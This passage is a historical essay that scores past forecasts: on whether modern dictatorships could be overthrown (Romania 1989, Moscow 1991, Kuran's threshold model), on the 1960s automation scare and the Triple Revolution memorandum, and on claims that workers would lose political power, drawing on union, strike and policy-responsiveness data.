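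Romania is a better test of the theory because its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had no Soviet troops in the country and was willing to kill. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall 2000) reports that Romania had only two known independent organisations in June 1989. Churches were among the few other places where people could organise. The authorities felt so secure that in August they told László Tőkés, a Hungarian pastor in the city of Timișoara, that he had to leave his parish by 15 December. He told his congregation, who came to protect him. Baptists, Pentecostals, students and other townspeople joined them.

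On 17 December the army and other forces fired on the crowds and killed nearly a hundred people. Two days later, 200 soldiers went to a factory to end a strike by its mostly female workforce. Official propaganda had prepared the soldiers to face foreign terrorists, but they met women who wanted heating, socks and chocolate for their children. Gunfire in the city died away that evening, and the next day the army let columns of workers into the centre and went back to barracks. Hall thinks the high command ordered the withdrawal mainly to stop the army from falling apart, but people in Timișoara took the withdrawal as support.

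Ceaușescu's control of the media made things worse for him. When party officials visited factories to deny the killings, some workers learned for the first time how bad they were. On 21 December he had a rally in Bucharest broadcast live. When the crowd began to shout "Timișoara", technicians took almost three minutes to cut the broadcast, and viewers across the country saw him falter. Protests grew in several other cities.

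Soldiers in Bucharest still fired on crowds that night. In the morning, state television announced that the defence minister was a traitor and had killed himself. Some officers moved their armoured vehicles away from the party headquarters, apparently on their own initiative. The secret police inside had machine guns and plenty of ammunition, but they scattered after Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. An army officer who was there believed they would have fired if Ceaușescu had stayed.

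Most of the revolution's roughly 1,100 deaths came afterwards. Hall blames small secret-police units that tried to look like a large force by using gunfire simulators, false radar signals and invented telephone reports. Romanian prosecutors have since accused the new leaders of causing much of the panic. If Hall is right, the units were trying to replace the soldiers they had lost with equipment, and they gave up soon after the new leaders executed Ceaușescu on 25 December.

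### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters who detained Gorbachev at his holiday villa in Crimea on 18 August 1991 included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB (the secret police). The next day they sent thousands of soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic in June, climbed on a tank and called for a general strike, and a few tank crews joined him. Commanders of the KGB's best assault unit inspected the crowd around his headquarters and refused to attack. They expected an attack to kill many civilians, and none of the plotters seemed willing to take responsibility for it. Yeltsin's election also gave officers a lawful leader to obey. The army withdrew on 21 August, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

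The dissident Andrei Amalrik had predicted in *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?* (1970) that the country would collapse in the early 1980s and that its non-Russian peoples would break away. The Soviet authorities sent him to a labour camp. The collapse came several years later than he predicted, and without the war with China that he expected to start it.

### Why the collapse surprised people

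Few others expected the revolution, even among those who took part. In an East German survey in early 1990, about three-quarters of respondents said it had completely surprised them. The true share was probably higher, since people tend to think afterwards that they had known what would happen.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, had found that earlier revolutions also surprised observers. Three days before the tsar fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported some disorder but "nothing serious". In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled.

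Kuran's explanation is that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. Let $x$ stand for a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and $S$ for the share of society the person expects to side with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x)$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the social rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows as that group gets bigger. $N$ is the satisfaction from being honest about one's views. A person's threshold is the value of $S$ at which the two sides are equal. Kuran also gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

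Consider two towns of ten people, in which each person protests once a certain number of others are already protesting.

| Town | Thresholds | Protesters at first | Protesters if the second person's threshold falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 2 |

At first only one person protests in each town, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Then one resident in each becomes slightly braver. In town A that makes two protesters, which brings in a third, who brings in a fourth, until only the person with a threshold of 10 stays at home. In town B the protest stops at two, because the next person is waiting for three. Before the change, the average threshold was 4.7 in both towns, so a secret policeman who knew only the average could not have told them apart.

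Hall applies the same reasoning to the people who serve the government. A soldier has good reason to fire if he expects the rest of his unit to obey, but good reason to leave before the others if he expects them to go home.

The model explains sudden collapses better than it predicts them, since nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. It also assumes that people ignore what would follow a revolution, because one person can hardly affect it. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, found evidence against this assumption in surveys taken in Sudan around the time of the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions of 2011. Sudanese people criticised their government less after those revolutions, and Shamaileh attributes this to a fear of instability caused by a recent civil war.

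The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that the crowds mattered less and that, outside Poland, the communist establishment brought itself down. A critical essay in The New York Review of Books quotes him comparing East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. The comparison supports Kuran's account better than Kotkin's, because depositors in a bank run withdraw their money when they see others doing so.

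### The governments that survived

The best evidence for the original claim comes from China in 1989. That May, crowds in Beijing stopped the first troops sent to enforce martial law, and General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The government replaced and later imprisoned him, brought in units from many parts of the country and kept outside news from the troops. On the night of 3 June the soldiers shot their way to Tiananmen Square, killing at least several hundred people, and the Communist Party has remained in power since.

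No one has seriously tried to overthrow North Korea's regime. The Kim family has held power since 1948, through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The regime controls information more completely than Ceaușescu did, but it still relies on more than a million people in the armed forces and on neighbours it requires to watch each other, and it could not survive if they all refused at once.

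*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) offers a political explanation for why some of these governments last, and gives technology no special role. Violent revolutions tend to provoke military threats, and in fighting these threats the new rulers build united parties and loyal security forces and destroy rival centres of power. This fits China, Cuba and Vietnam, and helps explain why governments that the Soviet army installed in eastern Europe were weaker.

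More recent protest movements have done worse. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, studied campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence, and counted a campaign as successful if it did so within a year of its peak. Of those that had ended by 2019, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. The nonviolent rate reached 65 per cent in the 1990s. After 2010 it fell below 34 per cent, and the violent rate fell to 8 per cent.

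Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned to divide movements and provoke them into violence, but puts more weight on changes in the movements. At their peaks, nonviolent campaigns drew an average of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent campaigns relied more on marches and less on strikes, and they organised online, which brought out crowds quickly but left weak organisations and made surveillance easier. More than half had a violent fringe, up from about a third. The number of new nonviolent campaigns rose from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s, so part of the fall in success rates may come from movements that never had much chance.

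Soldiers have continued to matter in the years after those figures end. They stayed loyal in Belarus in 2020 and in Myanmar in 2021, and the protests failed. In Bangladesh in 2024, the army would not shoot to save the prime minister, who fled to India. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit joined young protesters, and the president left the country.

### The score

Friedrich and Brzezinski's technical premise was right about weapons, since the communist governments kept control of nearly all of them until the end. It was less accurate about communications, because Romanians could hear foreign radio and most East Germans could watch West German television.

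Those who claimed that modern dictatorships could not be overthrown were wrong to assume that these governments no longer depended on ordinary people. The Stasi needed a larger share of the population to work for it than most police forces do, and every government in these cases still needed soldiers who were willing to fire.

Their political conclusion was a claim of permanence, which Romania clearly contradicted in 1989. Hungary in 1956 is a more doubtful counterexample, because the Soviet army reversed the result within two weeks. If the conclusion were judged only on the thirty years to 1986, it would have looked correct, though largely because Soviet soldiers obeyed orders in Hungary and Polish soldiers did in 1981. The forecast is a partial hit either way. Arendt and Kirkpatrick named no machine, so their technical premises are unscored. Their conclusions are misses. Arendt had begun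 to revise hers within two years of the Hungarian revolution, and Kirkpatrick published *The Withering Away of the Totalitarian State* in 1990.

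## The automation scare and the Triple Revolution memorandum, 1950 to 1970

While scholars in the United States argued over whether a crowd could still bring down a dictator, other American writers worried that workers at home were losing their power. They expected computers to run factories and offices with few employees. Howard Scott's Technocracy movement had made a similar prediction in 1932, but the later writers had seen a machine that could replace some of a worker's judgement as well as physical labour.

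### From Wiener to Michael

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and argued that anyone who competed with it would have to accept the economic conditions of slaves. He thought the new machines would come into general use in ten to twenty years and cause unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He feared that a small group of people would use the machines to control everyone else, though he did not expect the machines themselves to seize power.

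In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run an automated United States. Everyone else still has a vote, a house and a washing machine, but most men can choose only between the army and a public works corps, and they resent being useless more than they would resent being poor. They revolt and smash the machines, but some of them are happily repairing them before the revolt ends.

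The British sociologist Michael Young set *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) in the 2030s, in a Britain that picks its rulers by intelligence and effort. A committee has found that about a third of adults cannot hold an ordinary job, and many of them have become servants. The schools have promoted every clever child out of the working class, so the workers have no leaders. The smug narrator is sure the workers cannot revolt effectively, but he dies in a riot, according to a footnote.

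*Cybernation* (Michael 1962) predicted the effects of automation about twenty years ahead. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, coined the title word for automation combined with computer control. He reported that the Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only fifty in 1960. He expected computers to replace shop assistants, bank tellers and many middle managers, and to do creditable original thinking within two decades. He thought the damage would be hard to notice at first, because firms would mostly stop hiring rather than dismiss people.

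Michael thought that by the time the government recognised a crisis, automation might have displaced so many blue-collar workers that unions would be too weak to resist. He also doubted that voters could take the unions' place. The government would base its policies on computer analyses of data that only it possessed, and even if it opened its files, most people could not tell a good program from a bad one. The only opinions that mattered would be those of the few who could follow "the battles of the computers" and of others who cared about policy but were unfamiliar with computers. He expected most people to have plenty of leisure, little interest in public affairs and no objection to a governing elite.

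The Vietnam War soon tested this prediction. The Defense Department's computers held figures on enemy deaths and pacified villages, many of them secret and many encouraging. Yet by August 1968 a majority of Americans told the Gallup poll that sending troops had been a mistake. They could judge the war by its length and casualties without understanding the department's computer programs.

### The memorandum of March 1964

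The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) made the most famous forecast of the decade in a memorandum it sent to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March. The 26 people who signed the covering letter included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, the student leader Tom Hayden and James Boggs, a Black car worker from Detroit. Bayard Rustin, who had organised the previous year's March on Washington, and others added their names to the printed version. Myrdal noted that he agreed with the memorandum broadly, "though not entirely so".

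The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and cybernation. The committee thought that nuclear weapons had made war useless for settling disputes, and that a worldwide demand for human rights had reached the United States in the civil rights movement. The weapons and human rights revolutions both affected employment. Disarmament would threaten the six to eight million jobs that military and space spending directly supported, and Black Americans were demanding work while automation was eliminating jobs.

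"The Triple Revolution" argued that most people can buy things only because they have a job, and that their spending keeps other people employed. Under cybernation, it said, machines can raise output without earning wages, so the people they displace buy less. Factories then produce less than they easily could, and more workers lose their jobs. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and income had become "the main brake" on an almost unlimited capacity to produce.

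"The Triple Revolution" took its evidence from the years just before it appeared. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. The committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work, twice the official figure, because many had stopped looking. It also calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. That calculation is unfair to private industry because the period starts near the top of a boom and includes two recessions.

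The committee's main remedy was "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family, whether or not they worked. For the transition, it proposed training another 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, and building up to a million cheap homes a year. It also wanted the government to use licences to regulate the speed of automation. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented in a footnote. They thought machines would fill most of the new conventional jobs too, so job programmes suited only the old economy.

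The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution wrote much less about political power than about jobs. It warned of "perhaps political chaos" if the market were left alone, and of a "dehumanized community" that might emerge by default. It called the unemployed voiceless and wanted unions to organise them. But it believed that abundance could strengthen democracy, because people freed from dull work would have time to be citizens.

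The memorandum does not explain why a government would pay a permanent income to people whose work it no longer needed. The signers' economic answer was that industry needs customers, but a company gains little from customers who spend money the government has taken from it in tax. Their political answer was that the poor could organise, as Black Americans were already doing.

Boggs (1966), in *The Negro and Cybernation*, put much more weight on a political answer. He argued that employers could not control people they did not employ, so those shut out of production were free to use their political power. Black Americans were also entering teaching, social work and the civil service, where he expected people to decide how to distribute what the machines produced. He was right that they would gain offices, as the number of Black elected officials in the country rose from about 1,500 in 1970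 to about 9,000 in 2000. But people without jobs cannot strike, and Boggs did not say what would make other voters share with them.

Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the White House on 6 April. He listed what Johnson was already doing about poverty, mentioned a proposed commission on technology, and promised "thoughtful consideration" of the memorandum.

### Critics and the official answer

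In the conservative journal Modern Age, a critic mocked "our Triple Revolutionaries" and their plan to pay people who did no work. On the left, *Beyond Automation* (1964) took the forecast further, describing a future in which automated industry needed neither owners nor managers. Mattick (1962), a Marxist writing about Michael's report, had already raised the more basic objection that the work force had kept growing even though machines had been displacing workers continuously.

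Economists disagreed about why unemployment was high. Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers blamed weak demand, which a tax cut could fix. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist, thought the unemployed lacked the skills for the new jobs. By his figures, reported in The New York Review of Books, the unemployment rate for college graduates fell by more than 36 per cent between 1950 and 1962, while the rate for people with only a grade-school education rose by 13 per cent. Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, doubted in his Commentary article *Automation and the State* that even $30 billion of extra demand from the tax cut would do much for displaced miners, meatpackers and car workers.

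Johnson signed the tax cut in February 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent in January 1964 to 4.4 per cent in July 1965, before most of the American troops who served in Vietnam had gone there. The war later pushed unemployment lower by raising government spending and taking young men out of the labour market. Killingsworth's skill gap was real, but employers became less particular about education when they could not find enough workers.

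The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, whom Wiener had warned about automation in 1949, and the economist Robert Solow. The commission found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. Outside agriculture, the growth rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission saw no sharp break in technical progress and expected none in the next decade.

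The commissioners did not think the market would provide for everyone. They recommended that the government offer public service jobs to people who could not find other work, starting with 500,000, and that it consider a minimum income for all families. Their proposals were closer to the memorandum's than their calm tone suggests.

### Why employment kept growing

American employment and unemployment, annual averages:

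| Year | Civilian employment (millions) | Unemployment, everyone (%) | Unemployment, Black and other non-white workers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 65.8 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| 1961 | 65.7 | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| 1964 | 69.3 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
| 1966 | 72.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 1969 | 77.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 1970 | 78.7 | 4.9 | 8.2 |

Machines did make workers more productive. Output per hour in private business rose by about 3 per cent a year over the decade. To see why jobs did not disappear, let $Y$ be the country's output and $p$ its output per worker. Employment $N$ is then

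$$N = \frac{Y}{p}$$

Between 1960 and 1970, output per worker, $p$, rose by about 27 per cent. If output had stayed the same, about a fifth of the jobs would have disappeared. But output rose by about 52 per cent, so employment grew by about a fifth (1.52 / 1.27 ≈ 1.20).

Output grew that much because people and governments bought more. When a machine lowers the cost of a product, the saving goes to customers as lower prices, to workers as higher pay or to owners as profit, and most of it gets spent, some of it on more of the same product. Michael himself reported that the Bell telephone system's calls had risen by 50 per cent in ten years while its staff had grown by 10 per cent. The company added staff even though each employee handled about a third more calls.

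In other industries, demand grew too slowly to save the jobs. Michael's figures show that the chemical industry's output had risen 27 per cent since 1956, while its production jobs had fallen 3 per cent. Workers who lost these jobs needed other industries to expand, and many industries did. State and local governments added about 3.7 million jobs during the 1960s, largely in schools and colleges, where machines could do little of the work. Factories added more than two million jobs.

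New jobs did not appear automatically. The savings from a machine do not create jobs if people hoard them, and demand had been weak from 1957 to 1961. A laid-off miner in West Virginia also gained nothing from a teaching post in California. Michael had seen that new tasks might outnumber the available workers, but he greatly overestimated how much central planning it would take to keep it that way.

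### Willhelm and the cotton fields

Black workers shared in the recovery, but their unemployment rate stayed at about twice the white rate. Baron (1963), in *Negro Unemployment*, blamed automation and slow growth for a racial gap in unemployment that had almost tripled between 1948 and 1962. The gap in schooling had narrowed over the same years, so a lack of education cannot fully explain the change, and discrimination by employers probably mattered too. Officials also disagreed about the role of automation. According to *Why Moynihan Was Not So Misunderstood at the Time*, the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, stressed it, while the 1965 report on Black families by his assistant secretary, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, paid it little attention.

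In *Who Needs the Negro?* (1970), the sociologist Sidney Willhelm argued that white Americans had oppressed Black people in order to use their labour, and that automation was ending the need for it. He compared their position with that of Native Americans. White settlers had wanted Native Americans' land but not their labour, and had killed them or confined them to reservations. Willhelm thought civil rights laws would do little good, because employers could now reject Black applicants for their schooling instead of their race. In the subtitle of *The Economic Demise of Blacks in America* (1986), he raised the question of genocide.

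This was an exaggerated description of 1970. Two years earlier, about 1,300 Black sanitation workers in Memphis had stopped collecting rubbish. Martin Luther King was murdered after coming to support them, and the city then recognised their union, 65 days into the strike. The army was also still drafting Black men for Vietnam.

His best evidence came from cotton. *An American Dilemma*, Myrdal's 1944 study of American race relations, anticipated that a mechanical picker might come into wide use and noted that federal farm payments already rewarded planters for having fewer tenants. Machines picked almost none of the crop in 1946. International Harvester began producing a picker commercially in 1948, and by about 1970 machines picked nearly all of the cotton. History News Network's *When the Robots Take Our Jobs* estimates that about 3.7 million farm workers were displaced across the South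 between 1940 and 1970.

Economists have argued over whether machines pushed these people out or factory wages drew them away. In an earlier study, Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the fall in hand-picking to factory wages and 21 per cent to machines. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) also argued that workers in the Mississippi Delta region left first and that machines then allowed cotton farming to continue without them.

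Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, re-estimated the causes for 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and found that falling demand for pickers mattered more than better jobs elsewhere. Their most persuasive evidence is that the real pay rate for picking fell by 31 per cent, whereas growers who were losing workers to factories should have had to offer more. Demand fell partly because of machines and partly because the government paid growers to leave land unplanted. One such programme took 4.9 million acres out of cotton in 1958.

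The mechanical cotton picker did more to end hand-picking than to cause the migration north. Some six million African Americans had left the South by 1970, according to a modern introduction to Williams's *The Negro Exodus from the South*. The movement began during the First World War, and about 1.5 million people left in the 1940s, when the picker was barely in use. In earlier work, Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of the Black migration of the 1950s to the machine alone.

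### Losing work and gaining the vote

Black southerners gained political power as planters stopped needing their labour, although Willhelm's reasoning implied they would lose it. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to about 60 per cent two years later.

Planters' need for labour gave them a reason to keep these workers poor and voteless, and they could do so because they owned the workers' houses and controlled their credit. The workers therefore had little power even while their labour was needed. When Fannie Lou Hamer tried to register to vote in 1962, the owner of the Mississippi plantation where she had worked for 18 years told her to withdraw her application or leave, and she left. Grove and Heinicke cite Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, who argue that the southern elite stopped blocking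 federal welfare programmes only when machines had ended its demand for cheap field hands. Holley likewise credits the mechanical cotton picker with making the civil rights movement possible.

That probably overstates the machine's effect. The civil rights movement won its early victories in cities such as Montgomery, and migrants who had reached Chicago or Detroit could already vote for politicians who supported it. White Mississippians were still killing civil rights workers in 1964, even though machines by then picked most of the cotton.

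Planters also had a new reason for hostility toward the workers they did not need, "who could now vote", according to History News Network. They wanted these workers to leave before they elected anyone who would raise taxes, so they cut public assistance and opposed federal anti-poverty projects. Thousands went hungry or lost their homes. This was close to the abandonment that Willhelm predicted, but planters acted partly because the workers could vote, and many workers stayed and voted.

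### Factory closures and prisons

Many migrants had gone to cities that then lost their factories. Chicago lost about 60 per cent of its manufacturing jobs between 1967 and 1987. In 1996 the sociologist William Julius Wilson found that "most adults in many inner-city ghetto neighborhoods" were not working in a typical week (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Automation was probably not the main cause, because the country as a whole had nearly as many factory jobs in 1987 as in 1967. Much of the work had moved to suburbs, to the South or abroad, and housing discrimination made it hard for Black workers to follow.

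State and federal prisons held about 196,000 people in 1970 and more than 1.3 million in 2000. The sociologists Becky Pettit and Bruce Western estimated that 20 per cent of Black men born in the late 1960s had been to prison by their early thirties, compared with 3 per cent of white men. Among Black men who had not finished high school, the figure was nearly 60 per cent. Many states also bar people with felony convictions from voting, sometimes for life.

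Some scholars regard the prisons as a way of controlling people whom employers no longer wanted, much as Willhelm's theory would suggest. The concentration of imprisonment among men without a high-school diploma supports this view. But the national murder rate had doubled between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s, and voters, including many Black voters who lived where crime was worst, wanted action. Legislators then lengthened sentences and toughened drug laws. Western European countries also lost industrial jobs, but they did not imprison people on a similar scale. American prisons also kept filling in the late 1990s, when Black unemployment was falling to its lowest level in decades. Joblessness made these men easier to imprison, but it does not explain why the United States chose to imprison them.

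### Scores for the country and for Black Americans

Wiener's prediction for the whole population was due to come true by 1970, Michael's by 1982 and the memorandum's, under the thirty-year rule, by 1994. The technical premise was wrong in each case. Computers took over much routine work, but industry still needed large numbers of people, and no machine in 1982 did the original thinking that Michael expected.

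The dependence premise was wrong too. Civilian employment reached 99.5 million in 1982 and 123 million in 1994. The average unemployment rate of 9.7 per cent in 1982 is weak support for Michael, because it resulted mainly from high interest rates meant to stop inflation, and the rate fell to 5.5 per cent by 1988. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution was right about one trend. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who neither had a job nor sought one rose from about 3 per cent in 1964 to 8 per cent in 1994, though women entered the labour force in much larger numbers.

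Wiener's political warning has no score because he described a danger rather than an outcome. Michael wrongly predicted a passive public. The committee predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the country rejected policies like those the committee proposed. Congress never passed a guaranteed income, and riots followed in Los Angeles, Detroit and many other cities, but they came while unemployment was falling and often began with an encounter with the police. The committee's prediction therefore also counts as a miss, which means that Michael's forecast and the memorandum's were both wrong on all three parts.

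Willhelm's forecast for Black Americans was partly right. His technical premise largely held, since by 2000, thirty years after his book, machines had taken over cotton picking and much other unskilled work. He was right that cotton planters would stop needing Black workers but wrong that the country would, as the number of Black people with jobs roughly doubled between the early 1970s and 2000. His political conclusion was wrong for Black Americans as a group, who voted and held office in far greater numbers than in 1970. It came closest to the truth for Black men without a high-school diploma, many of whom had lost steady work, been imprisoned and sometimes lost the vote, though automation was only one of several causes.

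## The forecast that workers would lose their political power, 1964 to 2026

Most of the automation writers expected people to lose power because they would lose their jobs. From 1964 on, another group of writers, mostly on the left, argued that workers could lose power without losing their jobs. Several were trying to explain why the industrial working class had not carried out the revolution Marx expected.

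### Six versions

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the German-born philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that as machines did more of the work, the shrinking share of human labour meant "a decline in political power of the opposition". He thought the white-collar workers who replaced manual ones might join unions but were unlikely to become radicals. He expected rising living standards and a larger welfare state to reconcile other workers to the existing system. France and Italy still had militant labour movements, but he thought they would eventually follow the more advanced countries.

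In May 1968 at least seven million French workers went on strike. They won a 35 per cent rise in the minimum wage, and most had returned to work by the end of June, when voters gave de Gaulle's supporters a landslide. The French sociologist Alain Touraine concluded in 1969 that workers no longer led social conflict. In passages quoted by The New York Review of Books, he argued that knowledge now defined the dominant class, and that technicians, researchers and students had understood the revolt better than dockers and miners had. He still thought every strong movement needed workers, and he called the end of the working class a "meaningless" theme.

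In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the American sociologist Daniel Bell similarly expected technical skill to become the basis of power, though he did not share Touraine's sympathy for revolt. Lewis Coser replied in Partisan Review (1974) that factory workers had also been indispensable but had never been the masters. He argued that people who are needed gain power only if they are determined to act together. Veblen's engineers had failed for the same reason. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bell conceded that the question of who would manage politics was "an open one".

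The British historian Eric Hobsbawm was more cautious, asking in a 1978 lecture whether the forward march of labour had halted. He pointed out that manual workers had fallen from about three-quarters of the British workforce in 1911 to little more than half, and that strikes increasingly drew their strength from the trouble they caused the public, most of whom were workers themselves.

In *Farewell to the Working Class*, first published in French in 1980, André Gorz (1982) wrote that a society of mass unemployment was already forming, with a growing mass of permanently unemployed people, a privileged group with secure jobs, and temporary workers in between. He thought the old labour movement had rested on skilled workers whose bosses could not run a factory without them, and that automation had removed that dependence. He concluded that the aim was no longer to win power "as a worker" but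 to be free of work (quoted in ZNetwork's *André Gorz Was the Theorist Who Predicted the Revolt*).

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology, made the most extreme forecast, estimating in a 1995 article for Mother Jones that automation could displace as many as 90 million of the country's 124 million jobs. He thought this threatened the foundations of the American state, and that unions might disappear within three or four decades. In an interview with Harris, in *Jeremy Rifkin*, he predicted that by 2020 less than 2 per cent of the world's workers would do traditional assembly-line work.

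| Forecast | What would confirm it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Marcuse, 1964 | Workers grow richer, welfare spending rises and mass opposition to capitalism fades | 1994 |
| Touraine, 1969 | Conflict over who makes decisions displaces conflict over wages | 1999 |
| Bell, 1973 | Experts prevail over politicians and owners | 2003 |
| Hobsbawm, 1978 | The British labour movement has already stopped growing | 1978 |
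| Gorz, 1980 | Skilled workers lose control of production and permanent unemployment spreads | 2010 |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Assembly-line work nearly vanishes | 2020 |
| Rifkin, 1995 | American unions vanish | 2025 to 2035 |

Marcuse's test is flawed because either result fits his forecast. If workers won nothing, they were powerless, and if they won higher wages and pensions, the system had absorbed them. His explanation, that prosperity kept workers quiet, can be checked against events. Turchin, a scholar of political instability, points out that real wages for American men without a college degree have stagnated since the late 1970s. These men did not turn to socialism when their wages stopped growing, so something other than prosperity must have been keeping them from it.

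### Unions, strikes and wages

Organised labour did become much weaker. According to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, the share of employees belonging to a union in 38 mostly rich countries fell from 30 per cent in 1985 to 15 per cent in 2023/24. The share covered by a collective agreement fell less, from 47 to about 34 per cent, because in many countries an agreement also covers employees who don't belong to the union.

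Strikes fell further. The United States averaged about 289 large stoppages a year in the 1970s, each involving at least 1,000 workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) gives an average of 17.8 a year for 2006 to 2025. These figures miss most small strikes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* gives the official count for that year as 30, while a Cornell University tracker found 303 of all sizes. But the official definition has stayed the same, so the long decline is real.

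The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell much less than union membership, which halved. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in 2017 that the share in advanced economies was almost four percentage points lower than in 1970. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at 53.0 per cent in 2014 and 52.4 per cent in 2024.

### Machines, imports and laws

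The IMF attributed about half of the fall in the advanced economies' labour share to technology and about a quarter to global trade and investment. Turchin cites economists who instead blame employers' greater power over workers. The two explanations overlap, because a worker whom a machine could replace has less bargaining power even if the employer never buys one.

Technology explains the decline of unions less well. Canada and the United States use much the same machines, and in the early 1960s about three in ten workers in each country belonged to a union. The share is still about three in ten in Canada but has fallen to one in ten in the United States. Canadian law makes it easier to form a union and collect its dues. New Zealand abolished most of its support for collective bargaining in 1991, and the share of workers in unions halved within about five years, too quickly for automation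 to be the cause. The countries where at least half of workers belong to a union are mainly Nordic, and several of them let unions run unemployment insurance.

Trade hurt unions in manufacturing, where they had been strongest. *Employment Outlook 2026* (2026), from TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, links the opening of trade, especially with China, to the loss of about one in seven manufacturing jobs in the United States and one in ten in western Europe between 2000 and 2018. The service jobs that replaced them had fewer union members. Service workers can be organised, though, since 41 per cent of public employees in the OECD belong to a union, against 10 per cent in private firms.

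The British coal strikes of 1974 and 1984 show how much a government's preparations matter. In the winter of 1973 to 1974, the miners banned overtime, and the government put much of industry on a three-day week to save coal. When the miners then voted for a full strike, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election for February 1974 and lost. By the time the miners struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal at power stations, arranged to burn more oil and planned a large police operation. Many Nottinghamshire miners kept working, and the strike failed after a year. Mines had become more mechanized since 1974, but the government won mainly because it had coal reserves and the miners were divided.

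### What workers still get from governments

Public social spending in OECD countries rose from roughly 8 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 15 per cent in 1980 and 21 per cent in 2024. This is evidence against the forecast, because governments should have stopped spending money on workers if workers had lost their political power. Much of the later growth came from ageing populations, who need more pensions and health care, so it does not show that workers were winning new concessions, though it does show that voters could defend existing ones.

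Workers' presence in politics nevertheless shrank. The political scientist Oliver Heath found that the turnout gap between middle-class and working-class voters in Britain grew from less than five percentage points in 1964 to 19 points in 2010. Over the same period, the share of Labour members of parliament who had done manual work fell from 37 per cent to under 10. In the United States, people from working-class jobs have never made up more than about 2 per cent of Congress, so their share had little room to fall.

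In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of whose preferences influence American government policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each change at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change was adopted within four years. A change that one in five affluent people supported was adopted 18 per cent of the time, and one that four in five supported was adopted 45 per cent of the time. In a model that included average citizens, the affluent and interest groups, the estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for average citizens.

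J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they differed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir showed with simulations that the original model could miss the influence of average citizens even when they had some. These are serious objections to the claim that the middle has no influence. They are weaker objections to the same claim about the poor, because proposals that only the poor supported succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

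Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied several hundred German survey questions from 1980 to 2013 and found that policy followed the views of richer people and higher occupations when they disagreed with the poor and unskilled workers. This is more surprising than the American result, because German parties get public money and German unions are stronger. Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen disagree with this line of work. They looked at how much governments redistributed and concluded that the middle class in rich democracies gets roughly what it wants.

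These studies do not directly show a loss of power, because most of them begin after unions had started to decline. Gilens's 2012 book does cover 1964 to 1968, when American unions were near their strongest, but he found that policy in those years was only weakly related to the preferences of any income group.

### Workers who still moved politics

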